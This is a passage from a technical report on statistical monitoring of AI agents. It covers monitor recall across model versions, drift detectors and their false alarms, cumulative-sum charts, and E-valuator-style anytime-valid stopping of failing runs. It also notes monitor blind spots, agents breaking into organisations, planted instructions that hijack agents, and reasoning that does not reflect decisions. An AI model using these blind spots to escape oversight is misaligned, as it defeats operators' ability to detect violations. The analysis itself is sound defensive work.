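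Reports from the organisations that agents break into are more independent but incomplete. Hugging Face noticed its attackers, but Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the hearing that the Medicare breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. An operator relying on outside complaints might therefore have counted only one of these two incidents.

### Fewer flags for GPT-6 Astra

Fewer flags are good news only if recall has stayed the same. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, so recall measured on Sol may not hold for Astra and would need to be re-tested.

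Suppose Sol commits 100 violations and the monitor flags 80. If Astra, the new model, commits 50 and recall stays at 80%, the monitor will flag 40. It will also flag 40 if Astra commits 80 violations and recall falls to 50%. Astra also did better than Sol in OpenAI's other tests of its behaviour, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. To find out how much, OpenAI would need to know the monitor's recall on each model, which it could estimate by planting comparable violations in both models' records.

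## Drift detectors run for thirty days without drift: how often they raise false alarms

OpenAI could compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra because it knew which model had produced each run. But an agent's behaviour can also change without warning, such as when a supplier alters a tool or customers start to send different tasks. A drift detector looks for such changes by comparing recent data with a baseline, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a limit. It works without labels showing which runs were violations, so it avoids the main difficulty in estimating recall. However, two samples always differ a little by chance, so an operator who compares them every day will eventually get an alarm when nothing has changed.

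### A simulation with nothing to find

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured how often five common detectors raise false alarms by running them on data that did not drift. The data came from Adult Income, a standard set of about 30,000 census records with 14 features, such as age and occupation. The experiment did not involve agents. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the same records that served as the baseline, so every alarm was false. Singh tried batches of 50 to 500 records and ran each setting with five random seeds, for a total of 150 simulated days per batch size.

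The population stability index (PSI) divides a feature into bins, such as age bands, and compares the share of records in each bin. If a is a bin's share of the new batch and e is its share of the baseline, then

PSI = sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

The index is zero when all the shares match. Singh used ten bins and raised an alarm at 0.2.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test also examines one feature at a time. For every value, it compares the share of records at or below that value in the baseline and in the new batch, and reports the largest gap. If 40% of the baseline and 55% of the new batch are aged 35 or under, the gap at 35 is 15 percentage points.

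Two of the detectors examine all features together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) scores how alike two records are with a formula called a kernel. If nothing has changed, a new record should resemble old records about as much as it resembles other new ones. Least-squares density difference (LSDD) estimates how much more or less common each kind of record is in the new batch than in the baseline, and adds up the squared differences. For both, Singh's program judged whether a difference was unusually large by comparing it with the differences that arise when old and new records are mixed at random.

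The fifth method, adversarial validation, trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones. If the classifier does clearly better than guessing, the two sets must differ.

In a second experiment, Singh introduced real drift by gradually raising the ages in the data over ten days. The results below for that experiment use batches of 200.

| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 200 | Drift days flagged, 5-year shift | Drift days flagged, 20-year shift |
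|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

MMD had few false alarms, but it missed every shift, including one of 20 years. Singh attributes the misses to the default kernel, which was not sensitive to a change in one feature out of 14. An operator who chose a detector only for its low false alarm rate could easily have picked MMD. KS had the best balance, although it took about seven days to raise its first alarm with a five-year shift.

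### Why the stability index fails on small batches

The usual alarm levels for the index come from credit scoring, where banks use it to check whether current borrowers still resemble those on whom they built a model. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace these levels to a 1994 book by Lewis. In his example, a value below 0.10 requires no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for some investigation, and a higher value may mean the bank has to rebuild its model. The levels do not depend on the number of cases.

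Chance alone pushes the index above zero, and how far depends on the number of bins and cases. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, sets out the rule, which builds on earlier work by Yurdakul and Naranjo. If nothing has changed, and n and m are the numbers of cases in the two samples, then PSI ÷ (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins. The mean of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so the average index is

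(number of bins − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins, 50 new cases and a very large baseline, this is 9 ÷ 50, or 0.18, so an unchanged population would show a "moderate change" on an average day. The table gives the same calculation for other batch sizes, next to Singh's results.

| New cases | Average index by chance | Level that chance exceeds 5% of the time | Singh's false-alarm days in 30 (limit 0.2) |
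|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.085 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.056 | 0 |

With 50 cases, a single feature would exceed 0.2 on about 35% of days. If any of 14 independent features can raise an alarm, nearly every day would have one, which matches the alarms Singh recorded on 30 out of 30 days. But with 100 cases, the same calculation gives an alarm on only about 22% of days, while Singh recorded alarms on 29 out of 30.

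Nearly empty bins may explain the difference. The chi-square rule works well only if each bin is expected to contain at least about five cases, and features such as country of origin have many rare values. A bin with 2% of the baseline will be empty in about 13% of batches of 100. Because ln(0) is undefined, some software replaces the zero with a tiny share such as 0.0001, and that one bin then adds about 0.11 to the index. Potgieter and colleagues instead leave empty bins out of the sum, so the same data can give different values under the two conventions. Singh doesn't state which convention the program used.

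When there are many cases, the fixed levels fail in the opposite direction, by missing real changes. Suppose 60% of an agent's tool calls read files, 25% run commands, 10% search the web, 4% send email and 1% upload data to outside addresses. Uploads then triple to 3%, and file reads fall to 58%. The index is 0.023, well inside the "no action" range, although a security team would want to know about the extra uploads. With 10,000 independent calls and a large baseline, chance alone would push the index above 0.001 only about 5% of the time, so a limit adjusted for the number of calls would easily catch the change.

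However, a limit based only on chance would also flag trivial changes once there were enough cases, such as a rise in uploads from 1% to 1.1% over a million calls. To avoid this, Potgieter and colleagues ask the user to set the largest acceptable change in any bin's share, then test whether the real change is larger. An agent operator could set a different tolerance for each tool, such as five percentage points for file reads and half a point for uploads.

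### The arithmetic of repeated checks

If a detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm each day and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Testing 14 independent features separately each day at the same 5% rate would take 420 tests over the 30 days and raise 21 false alarms on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 14 features, each test gets 5% ÷ 14, or about 0.36%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm on one day to at most 5%. This doesn't correct for repeating the tests every day, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days can still be close to 79%. Limiting the chance for the whole month to 5% would mean dividing by 420 (14 features × 30 days).

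Stricter limits make real changes harder to detect. If a feature's average shifts by three standard errors (three times the typical chance variation in a day's average), a test at the 5% level would detect the shift on 85% of days. Correcting the test for 14 features would lower that to 53%, and correcting it for 420 would lower it to 20%.

Singh's detailed results show identical false alarm counts with and without the correction for KS, MMD and LSDD at every batch size, which contradicts the paper's claim that the correction substantially reduced false alarms. The counts are also surprisingly low. A single 5% test should give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but MMD averaged 0.18 and LSDD 0.34 across all batch sizes. Singh gives the corrected limit as 0.7% (twice the correct figure for 14 features), which would produce about 0.2 false alarms. The program may therefore have applied the stricter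 limit both with and without the correction. If so, the low counts don't describe these detectors at their usual setting.

In Ba's simulation, five of the 20 features had drifted, and the correction reduced the share of drifted features detected from 99.8% to 61.2%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, detected 91.2%. These figures need some caution, because 26% of Ba's alarms were false without any correction, whereas testing 15 unchanged features at the 5% level should have produced a false share of about 11%.

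### Average run length and the cumulative-sum chart

Continuous monitoring has no end date, so there is no total number of tests to divide by. Engineers who monitor factory processes instead use the average run length, which is the average number of checks until a detector raises an alarm when nothing has changed. (A "run" here is a series of checks, not an agent's task.) For independent daily tests with a 5% false-alarm rate, the average run length is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 days. An operator who will accept an average of one false alarm a year needs a daily false-alarm rate of about 0.27%.

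Average run length can also measure how quickly a detector reacts to a change. If the detector has a 20% chance of raising an alarm on each day after a change, the average detection delay is five days. An operator can compare two detectors by setting both to the same average run length without drift and seeing which one reacts sooner to a change.

A daily test is slow to detect small lasting changes because it ignores earlier days. The statistician E. S. Page addressed this in 1954 with the cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small departures from the baseline until they amount to strong evidence. For a measure that might rise, the chart works as follows.

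1. Calculate the measure's average and standard deviation from the baseline.
2. Each day, calculate how many standard deviations the new value lies above the baseline average.
3. Subtract an allowance, usually half the size of the shift that matters. For a shift of one standard deviation, the allowance is 0.5.
4. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
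5. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, such as 4.

Suppose an agent normally takes 20 steps per run, and its daily average has a standard deviation of two steps. After day 2, a change in one of its tools makes runs slightly longer.

| Day | Steps per run | Standard deviations above baseline | After the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
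| 3 | 22 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 23 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 24 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 22 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 23 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 (alarm) |

The total was last at zero on day 2, which also gives the operator a rough date for the change.

If daily values are independent and normally distributed, this chart runs for about 340 days on average before raising a false alarm. It detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation in about eight days on average. A daily test with the same false-alarm rate would raise an alarm at 2.75 standard deviations above the baseline, or 25.5 steps, and would take about 25 days to detect the same shift. For a sudden shift of three standard deviations, both methods take about two days.

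Detecting falls as well requires a second chart, which halves the average run length before a false alarm. Ten independent charts of this kind would raise a false alarm about every 34 days. A cumulative-sum chart will eventually raise a false alarm no matter how high its limit is, whereas an anytime-valid test caps the probability of ever raising one.

### What to track in an agent

The table below lists some measures that an operator could follow in an agent's logs.

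| Measure | Possible detector | A harmless reason for it to change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls to each tool | Stability index with a limit that depends on sample size | The operator adds a new tool |
| Steps per run | Cumulative-sum chart of the daily average | Customers send longer tasks |
| Share of tasks the agent refuses | Cumulative-sum chart of the daily share | A new model declines different requests |
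| Data read or sent per run | KS test, or a chart of the share of runs above a set volume | Month-end reports |

Averages can hide changes that cancel out. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in credit scoring, where one attribute can make borrowers look safer while another makes them look riskier, so the average risk stays the same. Similarly, if an agent's coding runs become shorter and its research runs longer, its average number of steps may not change. Separate charts for each type of task would reveal both changes but raise more false alarms.

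The formulas above assume independent cases, but an agent's runs are often correlated. A scheduled job may start 20 nearly identical runs, or an outage may make hundreds of runs fail in the same way. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs a day in groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs in the same group. Each day's runs then contain about as much information as 95 independent runs (1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5)). With ten bins, the stability index would average about 0.09 by chance instead of 0.009, and a 5% limit calculated for 1,000 independent runs would raise a false alarm almost every day.

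An operator can avoid this error by measuring how much whole days differ from one another during the baseline period, but this requires a long baseline. If the operator set the limit at the highest value from 28 comparable days, the upper end of Amazon's recommended range, about one new day in 29 would still exceed it by chance. To get only one false alarm a year, the operator would need either about a year of baseline data or an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

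### Updates, compromises and ageing baselines

An operator who gets an alarm knows that something has changed but not what or why. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks every potential customer's credit history. Each check adds to that customer's count of recent credit enquiries, so these customers all look riskier although their finances haven't changed. The equivalent for an agent would be a new version of the logging software that counts each retry as a separate tool call.

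The timing and spread of a change help distinguish a legitimate update from a compromise. An approved update is recorded in the change log, starts at a known time and affects every agent on the new version. If an attacker plants instructions in a document, the resulting change may affect only the runs in which an agent reads that document, and the log has no entry for it.

Updates are also far more common than compromises. Suppose 12 updates a year change an agent's behaviour enough to set off its detector, the detector also raises one false alarm a year, and an attacker compromises the agent once every five years. Even if the detector catches every compromise, only about 1 in 66 alarms would come from a compromise. Staff could easily get used to blaming alarms on the latest update.

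Software can check for some changes exactly, as it can with an agent's permissions. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, a proposal for managing agents at financial institutions, recommend storing a fingerprint of each agent's approved instructions and comparing it with the instructions in use. For the highest-risk agents, software would make this comparison at every run and check with the model's supplier every hour whether the model version had changed.

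If the model has changed, they would suspend the agent, discard its baseline and build a new one. For the highest-risk agents, the new baseline needs at least 500 sample runs that cover the agent's range of tasks, including edge cases and hostile inputs. Staff must read at least 10% of these runs and confirm that the reasoning is acceptable. This is expensive, but it reduces the risk that an agent's existing faults are counted as normal.

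A baseline that updates daily avoids the expense, but like Amazon's rolling baseline it can make a slow change hard to detect, even with a cumulative-sum chart. Suppose a measure rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day and the baseline is the average of the previous 28 days. The baseline lags by about two weeks, so each day's value is only about 0.15 standard deviations above it, however long the rise continues. The cumulative-sum chart described above would raise an alarm roughly every four or five months, compared with every 11 months when nothing is changing. An operator would have trouble telling these alarms from false ones, even though the measure would rise by 3.65 standard deviations in a year. With a fixed baseline, the same chart would detect the rise in less than three months.

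A fixed baseline eventually goes out of date, so a reasonable compromise is to keep it until someone approves a replacement, and to compare the old and new baselines before switching. The approver could then at least see a slow change.

### Seventeen simulated agents

Narayanan and Nagaraj also propose a detector for agents that looks for drift in the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. They argue that an agent could keep approving 73% of credit applications while its reasons changed, and a detector that tracked only decisions would miss this. They acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so they treat drift in the text as a reason for review.

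The detector converts each run's reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It averages the embeddings of the baseline runs and, separately, those of the latest 100 runs, then uses the angle between the two averages to measure the distance between them. A distance above the limit triggers a human review, and a distance more than 1.5 times the limit takes the agent out of service.

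In a simulation with 17 agents, the detector put all seven drifted agents and none of the other ten in the out-of-service range. But the simulation used random vectors as embeddings, without running a language model, and Narayanan and Nagaraj created the drift by shifting those vectors.

With seven detections out of seven, the formula used for auto mode's misses gives 95% confidence only that recall is above about 65%. Ten unchanged agents with no alarms are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 26%. The injected drift was also large, with even the weakest detection at 3.3 times the limit. The result is therefore little evidence of how well drift is detected when it is only just large enough to matter.

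The absence of false alarms was partly luck. Narayanan and Nagaraj set the limits so that a check on an unchanged agent would trigger a review 1%, 5% or 10% of the time, depending on the agent's risk tier. At these rates, ten independent unchanged agents would all pass a single check only about 55% of the time. If all 17 agents were unchanged, each round of checks would trigger about one false review on average. A company that ran the checks daily would have about 30 false reviews a month, although many would be repeats because the checks would use overlapping sets of 100 runs.

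One common way to set a drift detector's limit is to split the baseline in half and measure how far apart the halves are by chance. For the highest-risk agents, this compares two averages of 250 runs each, but the detector in use compares an average of 500 runs with an average of 100. The smaller sample makes the typical chance distance about 1.5 times as large (1/500 + 1/100 compared with 1/250 + 1/250). The limit was meant to flag 5% of unchanged agents in this tier, but the detector flagged about 90%. Narayanan and Nagaraj fixed this by repeatedly drawing random samples of 500 and 100 runs from the baseline and setting the limit from the distances between them.

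Their solution still assumes that runs in use vary as independently as random draws from the baseline, which they list as an open problem. To find out how well the detector works, they would need to test it on logs from real agents, with drifts of several sizes and enough repetitions to measure recall at each size.

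## E-valuator: checking an agent after every step without inflating false alarms

Drift detectors compare batches of runs, so an operator can't use them to decide when to stop a single run that is going wrong. A verifier model, often a language model, can help by scoring the agent's work after every step, for example by estimating the agent's chance of success. But each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm, as with daily tests for drift.

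*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check an agent after every step while limiting the false-alarm rate across the whole run. The method, first released in December 2025, works with any verifier's scores, and the operator doesn't need to know in advance how many steps a run will take.

### Two explanations for a run's scores

E-valuator compares two hypotheses about the scores a run has received so far. The null hypothesis is that they come from the distribution of scores in runs that end with a correct result, and the alternative is that they come from the distribution in runs that end with an incorrect one. E-valuator raises an alarm when it rejects the null hypothesis, so a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. Recall is the share of failing runs that E-valuator stops.

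An agent can break a rule and still complete its task, for example by opening files it had no right to read, or it can fail without breaking any rule. Sadhuka and colleagues tested only for failure and list detecting harmful runs as a possible future use.

To weigh the two hypotheses, E-valuator calculates a ratio after each step t:

M(t) = probability of the scores so far if the run will fail ÷ probability of the same scores if it will succeed

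The ratio starts at 1. Each new score multiplies it by how much more likely that score is in a failing run than in a successful one, given the earlier scores.

Suppose a verifier rates each step "good" or "poor", and the ratings are independent. In failing runs 60% of steps get a poor rating, compared with 40% in successful runs. Each poor rating multiplies the ratio by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and each good one multiplies it by about 0.67 (0.4 ÷ 0.6). After seven poor ratings in a row the ratio is 17.1, and after eight it is 25.6. If the alarm level is 20, E-valuator stops the run at the eighth step.

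### Why an alarm level of 20 limits false alarms to 5%

The level of 20 comes from Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. If α is the largest acceptable chance of a false alarm, then in a run that will succeed

P(M(t) ≥ 1/α at any step t) ≤ α

With α at 5%, 1/α is 20. The ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 in a successful run, however long the run lasts.

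A gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, stopping at $20 would leave them with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in fair games. The same limit applies to the ratio in a successful run, because it behaves like the gambler's money. In the example, it rises by half 40% of the time and falls by a third 60% of the time, so its average multiplier is exactly 1.

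In that example, a successful run has a 3.9% chance of ever reaching the alarm level. This chance is below 5% because the ratio jumps from 17.1 to 25.6 without stopping at 20.

Statisticians call a test with this property anytime-valid, meaning that its error limit holds however often someone looks and whenever they stop. A running measure of evidence that supports such a test is called an e-process. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) points out that the user can stop for any reason, such as reaching 1,000 tokens or seeing the evidence fall below 0.1, without affecting the limit. Many e-processes are valid for a given problem. Sadhuka and colleagues chose the ratio because its logarithm grows fastest on average in failing runs.

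Even so, the ratio may grow too slowly to catch a failing run before it ends. In the example, it reaches the alarm level only when poor ratings outnumber good ones by eight, which takes 40 steps on average in a failing run. If runs end after 20 steps, E-valuator would catch only about 29% of the failing ones. With a better verifier, which rates 80% of steps poor in failing runs and 20% in successful runs, the alarm would need only three more poor ratings than good, and E-valuator would catch over 99% of failing runs in the same 20 steps. The limit on false alarms is 5% with either verifier.

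### Estimating the ratio from past runs

Nobody knows the two distributions of scores exactly, so E-valuator estimates the ratio from calibration runs, which are past runs with known outcomes.

1. Split the calibration runs into two halves.
2. For each step number, use the first half to train a simple classifier that predicts from the scores so far whether a run will succeed.
3. Convert the prediction into a ratio. If g is the predicted chance of success and b is the share of calibration runs that succeeded, the ratio is ((1 − g) ÷ g) × (b ÷ (1 − b)).
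4. For each successful run in the second half, record the highest ratio it reached at any step.
5. Set the alarm level so that, with a chosen level of confidence, no more than a share α of successful runs will exceed it.

For example, if 80% of calibration runs succeeded (odds of 4 to 1), the ratio reaches 20 when the predicted chance of success falls to 1 in 6 (odds of 5 to 1 against), because 5 × 4 = 20.

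The last two steps are necessary because an estimated ratio no longer behaves exactly like a fair game, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply to it. They replace the exact guarantee with a weaker one that allows a small chance δ that the calibration runs were misleading and assumes that future runs come from the same distribution.

The new guarantee requires at least ln(δ) ÷ ln(1 − α) successful runs to set the alarm level. This is 59 runs when α and δ are both 5%, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Sadhuka and colleagues split the permitted error between α and δ in their experiments, which raises the minimum to 116 runs for an overall limit of 5% and to 765 for 1%. An operator would need about twice as many successful runs in total, because half of the calibration runs are used to train the classifier.

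With too few runs, E-valuator sets the alarm level to infinity and never raises an alarm. That satisfies any limit on false alarms, but recall is zero. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, had the same problem with another kind of monitor. In a test on web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration and could not set a valid threshold at either 5% or 10%.

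### Results on six sets of questions

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and three sets of other questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). Two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, used tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated their chance of success after each tool call. The third agent, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned step by step, and its verifier was a model trained to judge reasoning steps. In the main experiments, they used 20% of the runs for calibration and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

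The paper compares E-valuator with four other methods. The first two stop a run when the verifier's score falls below α. One uses the raw score, and the other recalibrates it to match real success rates. The third also uses the raw score but sets its threshold from calibration runs, as in steps 4 and 5 above. The fourth uses 1/α as the threshold for the estimated ratio, and lowers that threshold by a random amount at the final step to catch more failures.

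The first two methods use a run's chance of success as if it were the false-alarm rate. In an example adapted from Sadhuka and colleagues, 99,000 of 100,000 runs have a 0.5% chance of success, the other 1,000 have a 50% chance, and the verifier scores both groups correctly. Stopping every run with a score below 1% would end 495 of the 995 runs that would have succeeded, a false-alarm rate of about 50%.

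E-valuator stayed within its false-alarm limit on all six sets. Among the methods that did so, its recall was the highest or tied for highest. The results below are for HotpotQA with a limit of 40%.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with level 1/α | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score with calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

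The calibrated threshold on raw scores had far fewer false alarms than E-valuator, so their recall figures aren't directly comparable. But adding random alarms to the threshold method until its false-alarm rate matched E-valuator's 31% would raise its recall only to about 50%, so E-valuator's 78% recall is a real improvement.

Few operators would accept a monitor that stops 31% of successful runs, though. The verifiers were weak: on average, they scored a successful run above a failing one only 59–70% of the time, depending on the question set. Better verifiers would allow useful recall at lower false-alarm limits.

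Sadhuka and colleagues also measured how much computation E-valuator saves by stopping failing runs early. On MATH, the agent used 84% of its usual tokens and kept 86% of its correct answers, so accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The benefit was small, because skipping 16% of the problems at random would save about as much and keep 84% of the correct answers. The raw, recalibrated and calibrated-threshold methods needed over 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy on MATH. On the most favourable set, E-valuator kept up to 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

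### A single threshold does about as well

In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues compared E-valuator with their own simpler monitor, which raises an alarm when the latest score falls below a single threshold chosen from calibration runs. Their monitor has a strict version, whose false-alarm limit holds for nearly every possible calibration set, and a looser version, whose limit holds on average. They tested E-valuator with the fixed level 1/α and with the calibrated level described above.

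| Test | Higher recall | Earlier alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, solved by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B | E-valuator (calibrated) and the strict threshold about equal | Single threshold |
| Conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave | E-valuator (calibrated) | Single threshold |
| FineHarm, single harmful and harmless replies | Single threshold | Single threshold |

E-valuator with the fixed level 1/α had the highest recall on MATH when the false-alarm limit was low, but it exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral-7B's answers. The similar method in Sadhuka and colleagues' tests exceeded its limit on four of six question sets. An operator with only an estimated ratio therefore shouldn't rely on Ville's inequality alone.

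The two groups disagree about which method raises alarms sooner. Sadhuka and colleagues found that E-valuator stopped failing runs on MATH after 5.5 steps on average at a 30% limit. The other methods, including one very similar to a single calibrated threshold, took at least 6.8. Schirmer and colleagues found that the single threshold raised alarms earlier in every test, and about halfway through the run on MATH. Their measure of delay includes only the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches failures with late mistakes will look slower. They also used a different verifier for MATH. If each score is already reliable, the history of earlier scores may add little.

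The simpler design is probably the better starting point for an operator because it doesn't need a separate classifier for every step, or enough long calibration runs to train the later classifiers. E-valuator is worth trying when single scores are unreliable and failure shows up in how the scores change from step to step.

### A limit on false alarms does not guarantee recall

Schirmer and colleagues also replaced their verifier for Mistral-7B's answers with the model's own confidence in the words it produced, which requires no extra computation. At the same false-alarm limit, near 30%, recall fell from over 90% to about 50% because this confidence contained less information about mistakes.

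Recall also varies between tasks. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict failure on four benchmarks for agents that browse websites, use software tools and work at a command line. They set every threshold for a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, and average recall ranged from 56.1% on one benchmark to 93.0% on another.

In an extreme case, Gao tested a monitor that reads a model's internal activations on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions are meant to hijack an agent. The monitor scored unsafe attempts higher than safe ones 92% of the time, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Both results are possible because the 92% measures ranking across all attempts, while recall at a strict limit depends on how many unsafe attempts score higher than almost every safe one.

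An operator can limit misses instead of false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues set their threshold using failing calibration runs and kept the miss rate within its limit, although strict limits brought many false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues note that E-valuator's two hypotheses can be swapped to do the same. The swapped test would clear a run once the evidence of success was strong enough, and flag any run it hadn't cleared by the end. This could suit an operator who checks finished work, but the flags would come too late to stop an agent halfway through a task. Both approaches assume that future failures resemble past ones, and an attacker who adapts to the monitor can cause failures that don't.

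### When calibration runs stop resembling real ones

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) shows how badly a calibrated threshold can transfer to new work. At the chosen threshold, a guardrail that compares texts for similarity raised no alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models, Luna and Sol. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate should have been below about 1.6%. But on new legitimate tasks, with different request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of Luna's replies and 35.9% of Sol's. Raising the threshold to the calibrated level had also cut recall on Luna's replies from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

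Gao's results on AgentDojo are similar. Thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7–20.0% on new tasks, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. In both cases the calculation was correct for the calibration data, but the new tasks were different. Updating the agent's model could cause the same problem, so an operator would need to collect new calibration runs before relying on the old limit.

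*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) avoids calibration runs because rules tuned on one set of problems are unlikely to transfer to another. It adds up small pieces of evidence as a model reasons and applies Ville's inequality to the total. This gives a narrower guarantee, which limits alarms when the signal has no systematic trend towards stopping but doesn't necessarily limit them on runs that would have succeeded.

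Calibration is especially difficult for rare violations. In the tests on MATH, 43% of runs failed, so there were many examples of failure. Calibrating for the worked example's false-positive rate of 1 in 11,000 would require about 33,000 harmless runs, as many as testing for it. Confirming that those runs were harmless would take 2,750 hours at five minutes each.

At that example's prevalence of 1 in 10,000, an operator who assumed all 33,000 runs were harmless without reading them would probably include about three violations. With the minimum number of calibration runs, the alarm level equals the highest ratio among them, so one obvious violation could raise the level enough that most others would not trigger an alarm.

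### From one run to a whole deployment

E-valuator's limit on false alarms applies to each run separately. If agents do 1,000 runs a day that would otherwise succeed, a 5% limit allows about 50 false alarms a day. It also doesn't cap how many wrong results reach customers over a year.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a guarantee for a whole deployment. In its example, a hospital uses an AI assistant to answer clinical questions. The contract allows no more than 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and citations. This limit applies at every moment, so a good yearly average can't make up for a bad first week.

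The software gives each answer a confidence score and releases the answer only if the score passes a cut-off. For each of 15 possible cut-offs, a separate e-process measures the evidence that the error rate is within the 5% limit. The software certifies a cut-off when the evidence for it is strong enough, and always uses the most permissive certified one. It releases nothing until it has certified a cut-off. Ville's inequality limits the chance of certifying an unsafe cut-off, even as the model keeps learning from new cases.

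The guarantee allows a higher error rate than the contract does. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error rate at every moment is no higher than the budget plus an allowance for drift and a margin that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of released answers. Khosravi and Huo don't give the constants in the margin. If both constants were 1, with δ at 5% and no drift, the guaranteed limit for a 5% budget would be 31% after 100 released answers and 7.4% after 10,000.

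The method did better than this in experiments. Khosravi and Huo counted a failure whenever the error rate exceeded the budget itself. They found none in 480 streams of recorded answers, 100 streams from models that kept learning, or 160 streams arranged to imitate hostile shifts in the data. However, the method released no answers in 9 of the 16 hostile set-ups, which contradicts the claim that it alone stays within budget and keeps releasing answers in every setting. The main results on medical questions use a budget of 20% instead of the hospital's 5%, and even then the method released only 29–64% of answers.

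The guarantee covers only the errors that the automatic check detects. If the check misses half of the wrong answers, a detected error rate of 5% means that 10% of released answers are wrong. Khosravi and Huo assume a fixed rule-based check and leave imperfect checks, such as a language model acting as judge, as an open problem. Most agent violations have no rule-based check, so an operator would first have to measure the recall of the judge it used instead.

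## The Claude quality regressions of 2025 and 2026: how often to repeat an evaluation

A calibrated threshold or a measured recall describes an agent as it was when someone tested it, so operators have to repeat their tests. Attendees of NIST's workshops had no agreed rule for how often. Two episodes at Anthropic help to work one out. In both, Claude gave some users worse answers for weeks, and the company later published the cause and start date of each fault. These faults affected quality, not security, but because their start dates are known, we can calculate how long they went undetected. Operators can rarely do that for violations because they rarely know when one began.

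### Six faults and their dates

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the 2025 faults to the servers and software that run Claude. On 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers sent many more requests to those servers. Two other faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put odd characters into answers, such as Thai words in an English reply. The other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word.

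The 2026 faults were in products built around the model, chiefly Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces users' complaints to three changes. The company lowered the default reasoning effort to shorten users' waits, a trade-off it later called wrong. It also meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had made its choices. Finally, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep most final answers under 100 words.

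| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Odd characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Not published |
| Probable words discarded | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | About 10 for Haiku 3.5 | Not published |
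| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Not published |
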